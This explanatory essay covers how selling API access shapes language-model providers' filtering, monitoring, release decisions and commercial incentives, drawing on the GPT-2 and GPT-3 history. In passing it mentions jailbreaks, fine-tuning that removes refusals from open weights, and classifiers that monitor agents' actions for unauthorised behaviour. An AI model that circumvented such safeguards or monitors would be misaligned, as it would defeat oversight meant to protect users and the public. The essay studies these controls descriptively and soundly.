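# How selling API access to language models shapes what developers filter, restrict, monitor and release

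## What does a developer keep control of when it sells API access?

Language models differ mainly in their weights, the numbers they learn in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model for any purpose or alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and instead sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the API over the internet, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the API returns only the answer.

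Customers usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. It compares this with the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, meaning that Meta has published its weights for anyone to download. That model needs at least eight specialised Nvidia chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of a server. Many people who could legally download such a model will therefore rent access to it instead. Hardware is a weak barrier for smaller models, though, since some of the reduced versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

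### The path of one request

Suppose a tutoring company buys API access from OpenAI and uses it to build a mathematics chatbot for schools. OpenAI is the API provider, the tutoring company is its API customer, and the pupil who types a question is the end user.

The pupil's question goes first to the tutoring company, whose software adds text around it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an example from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The software first lists a few mathematics questions with their answers, then a question about the 1996 US presidential election with the answer "Sorry, I only answer questions about mathematics," and finally the pupil's question. The model continues the pattern and, if the method works, declines questions on any other subject. Since the added text passes through the provider's computers, the provider could notice if the company, without saying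 so, expanded the chatbot beyond what it had promised.

The company's server then sends the package on with its account details. It can add what OpenAI calls a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and advises customers to hash the username or email address (scramble it into a fixed code) so that OpenAI receives a consistent label instead of a name. Anthropic offers its customers a similar option.

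By this point the provider has already made two choices that affect the answer. It chose the training data, and could have left out material it did not want the model to learn from. It also trained the model to refuse certain requests. Trained refusals are imperfect and vary between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, its flagship model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

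The provider also controls the checks that run around the model. It can check whether an account may use the model and whether the account has exceeded its rate limit, the number of requests it may send in a given time. Safety classifiers, separate models that look for signs of harm, can examine the request and the answer. *Safety checks*, part of OpenAI's documentation for API customers, describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. A customer that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also take the milder step of delaying the start of an answer while it runs further checks. When it is confident in a case, it can block a single end user by their safety identifier, but it "cannot currently unblock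 an individual identifier."

The identifier is optional, but according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that sends none may lose access for its entire organisation when suspicious activity passes the threshold. One pupil with an interest in hacking could then, in principle, cause every school to lose the chatbot. If the customer sends identifiers, it may lose access only for the one user. The tutoring company therefore has a commercial reason to tell its users apart and police them, which gives the provider some control over people it has no contract with.

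After the model has answered, the provider may still have a log of the request. It can analyze stored requests more slowly and across many conversations, which can reveal patterns that no single request would show. Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their traffic. For these customers, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests. Finally, the provider can switch the model off, replace it, or remove a capability for everyone at once.

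More recently, providers have begun to check the model's own actions, because customers now let models run programs and carry out long tasks unattended. OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may prompt the user to review the action, whereas in the API the task stops. All these descriptions come from the providers. They show what a provider can do at each point, but give little information about how often it acts or how often it is right.

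### When a cloud company stands in between

Many customers never deal with the developer directly, because they buy the model through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, together with the rest of their computing. The developer and the cloud provider then split the controls, and the split varies from one arrangement to the next.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure itself and states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar separation in *Data protection*, written for Bedrock customers. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, and the developer cannot see the logs or prompts. The developer keeps only its usage policy, which customers accept, and whatever it trained into the model. AWS is responsible for identifying customers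 who break the policy and may suspend them.

Anthropic's models on Microsoft's platform work almost the other way round. Customers pay through Azure under Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* arrangement, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* specifies that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, even on Microsoft's hardware. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards there can flag content for Anthropic's staff to review. The evidence for Vertex is second-hand. In *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a customer's question on a Microsoft forum, Sondre (2026) quotes a promise in Anthropic's documentation that Anthropic receives no conversation data when the model runs on Vertex or Bedrock.

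When a cloud company resells a model, the contract determines whether the cloud company or the developer can monitor users, and the terms can change even on one platform. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, with human review. Earlier models had no such condition. Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some eligible customers. AWS staff may review what its classifiers flag, but AWS does not pass the material to Anthropic.

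### What survives when the weights are published

Publication leaves some of these controls inside the file that people download and removes the rest.

| Control | Under API access | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer chooses it, and can train a replacement model | The choice stays in the weights, but others can train the missing material back in |
| Trained refusals | The provider can strengthen them at any time | They come with the weights, and further training can remove them |
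| Safety classifiers | The provider or its cloud partner runs them | They run only if whoever hosts the model installs them |
| Rate limits | The provider sets them | The user's hardware is the only limit |
| Account checks | The provider can refuse or cut off a customer | The developer can vet downloaders, but copies can pass from hand to hand |
| Stored logs | The provider or its cloud partner can keep them | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
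| Withdrawal | The provider can end access | The developer cannot recall copies |

OpenAI sells API access but has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss. In the documentation for these models, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could train away the refusals and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that use the models may have to recreate the safeguards that come with the API.

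Guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, says that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable." A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still filter, log and suspend use just as OpenAI does, but a user who dislikes its filters can run the same weights through another host or on their own hardware.

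Even advocates of open weights accept that releasing weights means losing control. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 270 organisations had signed by August, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It counters that closed models also suffer breaches and misuse, and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't change the table's comparison, since a provider can have every control in the middle column and use them badly.

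### Structured access

Shevlane calls this controlled arrangement structured access. The developer lets people use a model's capabilities without giving them the model itself, and designs the interaction to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the model. He compares it to laboratories that print DNA for customers and must screen orders because someone could request part of a weapon.

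Use controls, which govern who may use the system, for what, and how, serve the first aim. Some are built into the software, such as a trained refusal or a filter on the output. Others are procedural steps a person must go through to reach the model. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. It could strip medical text from the training data, or it could leave the data alone, ask prospective users what they intend to do, and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Removing the text would presumably also make the model worse for someone translating drug leaflets or studying anatomy, whereas vetting users would not.

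Applicants can lie, so procedural controls also depend on monitoring, which is possible only while the model stays on a computer whose traffic somebody can watch. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a current example of procedural control. OpenAI reviews applicants who want access to wider cybersecurity capabilities and ties each approval to a particular person or organisation, project and model.

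Controls on modification and reproduction serve the second aim. Without them, controls on use achieve little, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer prevented, and a user who also has the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures. A developer that offers access through an API withholds the weights, code and data. It cannot fully prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, but a quota on queries slows this down.

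Providers also deliberately relax these controls by offering fine-tuning through an API, which gives customers some power to alter a model. The provider trains a variant on the customer's examples and runs it for them without handing over the weights. The provider can vet the proposed change, as Shevlane suggested, and test the result. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

A file of model weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool they can run on a suitable computer. Shevlane argues that a developer who can only choose how much information to disclose will never find an amount that permits the good uses and blocks the bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code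 online and could use it fully. API access avoids this all-or-nothing choice by letting people use the tool without receiving the information, so the developer can allow some uses and block others. A developer can also lock a model that runs on the user's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane thinks this is difficult.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane also addresses the objection that API access concentrates power in developers who have "a commercial interest in selling AI services." He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, and that a free download lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. Both points are sound as far as they go, but they describe what could be built around the API. In the case he studied most closely, GPT-3, he notes that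 OpenAI decided for itself which applications to permit. Selling access through an API gives a provider these controls, but whether it uses them, and on whom, depends on its motives.

### A range of options

API access and open weights are two of the six levels of release that Solaiman (2023) distinguishes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. The next levels are staged release, in which the developer releases a model or larger versions of it step by step; hosted access, such as a chat website; API access, which lets researchers and programmers do more with the model; downloadable weights; and full openness, which includes the training data and documentation. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control.

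One model can occupy several of these levels at once. OpenAI planned a broad release for Astra but at first reserved its use for advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. OpenAI also sets the model to refuse more requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. An API provider can set different limits by customer and by capability, and can change them within a week.

A developer can easily move along the scale toward open release, but can't easily move back. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and could have stopped after any of them. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after hosting began, so the company could no longer choose when to release them.

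## How did developers move from publishing models to selling access?

Before 2019, AI researchers usually published a trained model with the paper that described it. OpenAI, which had begun as a non-profit research lab, broke with that custom on 14 February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), but released only a much smaller version. In June 2020 it announced an API for GPT-3, a far larger successor, but did not release the model's weights.

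OpenAI described its releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as gradual. It released GPT-2 in stages, each time putting a larger version online permanently, until it had published the full model. With GPT-3, it gave more customers access at each stage but kept control of the model. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it earned nothing by delaying GPT-2's release, but from 2020 it could charge for access to models it withheld.

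### The argument over GPT-2

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word using 8 million web pages, and it could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam or phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew others could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what should follow.

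Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers mostly saw nothing special in GPT-2 and thought OpenAI was withholding it to attract the press. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up.

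Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a fuller case for publication in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Society has to restrict access to engineered viruses because knowing about them protects nobody, but doctored photographs lose most of their power once people know how easy they are to make. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew about the trick, while Photoshop has done little damage in decades of widespread use. By that reasoning, publishing GPT-2 would protect the public better than hiding it. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to help a propagandist, though according to a correction to his article, its unselected samples were closer to the ones OpenAI had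 showcased than he had thought.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people rely on words far more than on pictures to communicate. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality had been recognisable by their near-identical format, but GPT-2 could write any number of short comments that all differed. I think this answers Zhang fairly well for text of that kind, because a reader who knows that fake comments exist still can't tell which ones are fake.

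Howard estimated that anyone could train a copy within a month by renting 80 graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He ended up undecided. A couple of months' warning seemed useful to him, much as security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. But a government that wanted to sway a foreign election could easily find $100,000, while the small groups that might defend against it could not.

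Zelikman and Zhang disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. They disagreed mostly about whether anyone would use the extra months well.

### What OpenAI looked for between stages

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began using the term "staged release" and said that the time between releases would let people study each model.

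| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

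Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI wanted to know whether anyone was preparing to misuse the model, whether readers believed its text, whether software could detect that text, and what biases the model had. It shared the larger models with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI could provide some of this access through a secure interface instead of handing over a copy of the model.

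*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, summarises the contract. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research. They had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and show it any paper 30 days before submission, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI thus offered a free form of controlled access a year before the API.

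The partners' results were not especially reassuring. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had said in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

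The absence of visible misuse mattered more. OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring could miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

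It was a weak test even for ordinary spammers, because until November the public had only the smaller models, which OpenAI considered less dangerous. OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plans, but never specified how much misuse or which findings would be enough.

### Copies from outside

Meanwhile, others were rebuilding the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained an imitation with free computing from Google and announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that shares its title with Leahy's own essay, recounts that he invited objections and talked to OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They did not convince him, but a later conversation with a safety researcher did. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers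 should by then be used to respecting one another's warnings.

His model was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, so withholding it was largely symbolic. In an *Addendum*, he argued that even a poor copy might save someone else computing time in building a better one.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a model the size of the full GPT-2 in August 2019 (*OpenGPT-2*). The students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 made sense only if the model was hard to copy, and that language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other language models. They also released a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language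 dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

These copies weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. In May, OpenAI had already justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model partly by saying that many others could train something similar. In August it said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November it acknowledged that others had released larger models, and said it was completing the staged release to give other developers a test case. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release on 5 November.

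Withholding the full model had delayed a public copy by about six months, from February until the Brown students published theirs. The cost of a copy then kept falling, and Willison (2024) put it at around $20 in *GPT-2 five years later*.

### GPT-3 and the private beta

GPT-3 was much harder to copy. At its launch, VentureBeat reported an estimated training cost of more than $12 million, over 200 times the value of the computing the Brown students had used. OpenAI could therefore expect to control the supply for longer, which made withholding the weights more effective and more profitable.

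OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, open only to customers it had accepted (OpenAI, 2020). Early users included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet and Reddit. Access was free for the first two months, and OpenAI reviewed each customer's app before it went live, a practice it later dropped. Academics could apply to a separate programme, which already had tens of thousands of applicants but started with very few researchers.

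Researchers who disliked OpenAI's choice of partners for GPT-2 could still download the smaller models, but they could study GPT-3 only if OpenAI gave them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that when a developer controls access, auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access.

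### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI gave three reasons in its announcement for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The first was to raise revenue for research, safety and policy work. The need for revenue would have led to an API, or something much like it, even if OpenAI had not worried about misuse. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm with capped investor returns, had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, and had no other product. If it had published the weights, any cloud company could have hosted GPT-3 and undercut OpenAI's price.

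The second reason was that the models were too large and expensive for most people to run. GPT-3 needed an estimated 350 gigabytes of memory, so a small business could use it only if somebody else hosted it. That explains why OpenAI offered an API, but OpenAI could have released the weights as well. Small businesses would still have rented access, while universities and large companies ran their own copies. OpenAI (2024) later discussed the decision in a submission to the US government, where it quoted the other two reasons and left this one out.

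The third reason was the risk of misuse. OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every use of its models, and that an API let it adjust access if some proved harmful. An API does allow this, but it can also make misuse easier. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a public API for producing text at scale could let unskilled people use it maliciously, which they called "a substantial threat." An API open to anyone who signed up might have been more useful to a casual spammer than a file of weights he couldn't run. OpenAI's safety argument therefore depended on vetting and monitoring its customers as well as on keeping the weights private.

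Concern about misuse would have justified controlling access to GPT-3, but not necessarily selling it. OpenAI could have shared the model with researchers under contract, as it did with GPT-2, or kept it for internal use. It argued that working with paying customers would teach it how to deploy later systems safely. That is plausible, but a company that only wanted customers could make the same argument.

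Some later evidence suggests that the control was useful. OpenAI's submission describes how OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't measure how much the hackers lost.

In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft called the licence exclusive, although API customers kept their access. The deal gave OpenAI another commercial reason to keep the weights private, since an exclusive licence is worth little if anyone can download the model. The deal was still compatible with the safety argument, because Microsoft was a single known company that could apply its own controls.

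By 2022 OpenAI was widening access to other models in steps. It first offered DALL·E 2, an image generator, as a hosted service and began offering it through an API seven months later. In November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to the public as a website.

### Open alternatives and the question of motive

Other large developers were also becoming more closed. Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Safety concerns could explain this pattern, since larger models can do more harm, but commercial motives could explain it equally well, since larger models also cost more to build and are worth more to competitors. DeepMind kept its Gopher model entirely closed, so companies could have reasons to withhold a model even without API revenue.

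Some developers responded with open models. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy helped found, published the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, along with its code and training data. In 2022 Meta built OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, and gave researchers the weights on request. Meta's researchers complained that API access without weights made models hard to study. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, published BLOOM, a model of similar size. Its members objected that wealthy organisations built most large language models and often kept them from the public.

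The availability of similar models elsewhere helped persuade OpenAI to publish GPT-2 in 2019. By the end of 2022, outsiders had built models of GPT-3's size, but OpenAI still had not published GPT-3's weights. If misuse had been its only concern, it would have had less reason to withhold them than in 2020. However, OPT-175B was available only to approved researchers, and models of similar size can differ in ability. OpenAI might also have wanted to keep control over GPT-3, which it could not regain after publishing the weights. Even so, the contrast with GPT-2 suggests that by then commercial reasons were enough to keep the weights private, whatever OpenAI's main reason had been at first.

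OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had no access to sell, so that decision is better evidence than the GPT-3 launch that fear of misuse alone could influence the company. Anyone who thinks OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity will discount this evidence. OpenAI's motives for the GPT-3 launch are harder to determine because safety and revenue both favoured keeping the weights private. The private beta turned away possible customers, but a company with too few computers or an unfinished product might have started the same way.

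## When does it pay an API provider to restrict its own customers?

When OpenAI launched GPT-3, keeping the weights private served both safety and revenue. These goals conflict once a provider has paying customers, because it loses revenue when it blocks requests, bans accounts or asks for proof of identity. Even a company that cared only about profit would sometimes impose these restrictions, since people harmed through its model may sue, governments may fine it, and customers who read about the harm may switch to a competitor.

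### The basic calculation

Suppose a provider is thinking of adding a safety classifier that blocks some harmful requests. Running it takes computers and staff. The provider also loses sales, both from customers who wanted what the filter blocks and from customers whose legitimate requests it blocks by mistake. (Count each lost sale as the price minus what the provider would have spent to serve it.) In return the filter prevents harm, but much of that harm would have fallen on other people. The provider saves only the share that would have come back to it in lawsuits, penalties and lost trust. Call this share s. On profit alone, the provider should install the filter if

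s × harm prevented > running cost + lost sales

or, put differently, if

s > (running cost + lost sales) ÷ harm prevented

A hypothetical filter costs $3 million a year to run, loses the provider $2 million in sales and prevents $20 million of harm. Its total cost is $5 million, so it pays if the provider would otherwise have borne more than 25% of that harm. The table, whose figures are also invented, shows what happens when the market changes.

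| Situation | Running cost | Lost sales | Harm prevented | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and misusers have no good alternative | $3m | $2m | $20m | 25% |
| Customers can move to a rival without the filter | $3m | $10m | $20m | 65% |
| Misusers can switch to another model | $3m | $2m | $8m | 62.5% |
| Both can switch | $3m | $10m | $8m | 162.5% |

In the last case the filter almost never pays, because a provider would rarely expect its share of the harm to exceed 100%. The share can exceed 100% in principle, since a jury may add punitive damages or a scandal may drive away business worth more than the harm.

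Sales lost to a rival hurt the provider but are not a loss to society. When competition raises the lost sales from $2 million to $10 million, the extra $8 million goes to the rival, and those customers still get their service. Society loses only when customers give up the service altogether. Their loss is probably larger than the $2 million the provider used to earn from them, because people usually value a service at more than its price. If it is $6 million, the filter costs society $9 million, including $3 million to run it, and prevents $20 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But a provider that expects to bear half of that harm itself would save $10 million and lose $13 million in sales and running costs, so it leaves the filter off.

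Society still suffers the harm when a misuser switches to another provider. If the filter prevented only $8 million of harm, it would no longer be worth its $9 million cost, even to society.

If every company had to run the filter, neither group could switch to a provider without one, and the required share would fall back to 25%. The provider in the example could therefore gain from a law requiring a filter that it would not run alone. But the law would have to cover the other models that misusers could use, including those people have already downloaded.

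The same calculation can also lead a provider to restrict too much. A provider counts its own lost sales but not everything its customers lose. If few customers would leave over it, blocking every question about medicine might lose the provider little revenue while doing much more harm to the people who needed an answer.

### What a lost sale costs

The sums at stake are now very large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and Anthropic's at about $17 billion. But Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

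Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects the current pace over a year, also differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated a figure of nearly $70 billion from unnamed sources in late September, but according to iXBT's report, OpenAI told investors that same month that it was about $50 billion. A quarter with $10 billion of revenue fits the lower figure better.

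It is harder to say how much of this comes through the API. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the API had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in a month, but its share of the total remained unclear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in most of the company's revenue, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). Those customers presumably include companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff as well as API customers. Anthropic has depended on the API for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of its revenue came through the API.

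An API provider can depend heavily on a few customers. Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. In the 12 months to September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000, and more than 1,900 of them at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Two clients account for about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If that share held in the third quarter, those two paid Anthropic about $3.4 billion in three months. To pay for itself, a restriction that either of them strongly disliked would have to prevent far more harm than one that affected a thousand hobbyists.

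A provider that loses a customer also loses what that customer would have spent later. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were paying it about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had cut back or left. Few businesses grow like that for long, but a manager who expects the trend to continue has reason to be lenient with a promising start-up.

The cost of turning a customer away also depends on whether the provider has spare computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. When some of that capacity is idle, refusing a customer saves almost nothing, and the provider loses nearly the full price. When capacity is short, the provider can give what it frees to the next customer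 in the queue and loses very little. A provider can therefore be stricter during a shortage without losing much revenue, and outsiders may mistake this for caution.

Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue if the $50 billion figure for that revenue is right. A company valued on its growth has good reason to worry about even small losses of sales, though a serious incident could also damage its valuation.

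### When rivals do not follow

Customers can switch easily. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Models under six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the preceding quarter, so customers evidently change models often, though many may stay with one supplier. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that developers move the cheap work first and keep paying for the strongest models where quality matters. A provider with a clear lead can therefore impose more restrictions before customers leave.

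Anthropic tested this in 2026 with its 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos, announced in June as a way to look for new kinds of cyberattack. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company acknowledged that customers accustomed to zero data retention would dislike the policy and that it posed real risks to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow." Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that customers did dislike it, that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, and that in November Anthropic began to let business customers hold the 30 days of records on their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them but its staff cannot read them.

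The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition pushed Anthropic to change the rule. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already developing the new system, perhaps before OpenAI made its offer. The rule's effect on sales is also uncertain. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%, and thezvi mentions the retention rule as one reason, alongside several unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra.

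However, Anthropic kept the restriction in a form that customers would resent less, so that it could keep some of the benefit and lose fewer sales. The benefit may be smaller too, because the customer now decides how to respond to an alert. Anthropic had also exempted the latest version of its Opus model from the original rule. That makes sense if misusing Opus could do less harm, since the rule would have annoyed customers just as much but given less protection.

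Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't accept similar constraints. The company had an interest in listing every conceivable risk for investors, so the statement is weak evidence of how much business it has lost. It does show that the company's managers consider competitors' positions when they weigh a restriction.

### Safety that customers want

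Making a model safer can also increase sales if customers prefer the result. OpenAI's best early example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow users' intentions. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" the InstructGPT models. It had started the work as research on making AI systems do what people intend, without a commercial purpose.

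Customers liked these models because they stayed on task and were less likely to produce harmful or false answers. They also needed fewer examples in each prompt than the original GPT-3, which left more room for the customer's own text. OpenAI had introduced rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, but they also helped customers control their bills. A provider will adopt a safety measure that earns more in extra sales than it costs to run, even if the harm it prevents would not have affected the provider.

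But InstructGPT was better at many things at once, so developers may have chosen it because it followed instructions and barely noticed that it was less offensive. OpenAI gave no figures for developers' preference and did not separate the two effects. It also admitted that safety and profit would not always go together. Stronger models may take longer to test, which delays sales, and a tool that writes marketing copy can please its users while filling the internet with poor text.

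Whether a restriction pays depends largely on who would suffer the harm it prevents. A tutoring company doesn't want its chatbot to insult pupils or teach them wrong answers, and will pay more for a model that avoids both. It has no comparable reason to pay for a filter that stops somebody else from writing scam emails. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. That is plausible when the businesses themselves would be harmed, but it gives no reason to expect them to pay to protect strangers.

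Controlling a model more tightly also has a downside for customers. In September 2026, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and keeping it from giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. Customers want a model to leave their files alone unless asked, but they also want it to finish the job.

### How much harm a restriction prevents

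The amount of harm a restriction prevents is the hardest number to estimate, and a provider can be badly wrong about it. Before GPT-3 had customers, OpenAI worried most about organised disinformation. Propagandists had until then written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's answers. A pilot study later showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. A limit that prevents almost no harm isn't worth even a small loss of sales, however much of the harm would have fallen on the provider.

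Experience with customers also changed which harms OpenAI considered. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and it had planned little for some of the misuse it found, such as spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Providers can discover such misuse because they see the traffic. But the number of actors they stop is a poor measure of the harm they prevent, since some of those actors will have moved to another model or gone back to writing spam by hand.

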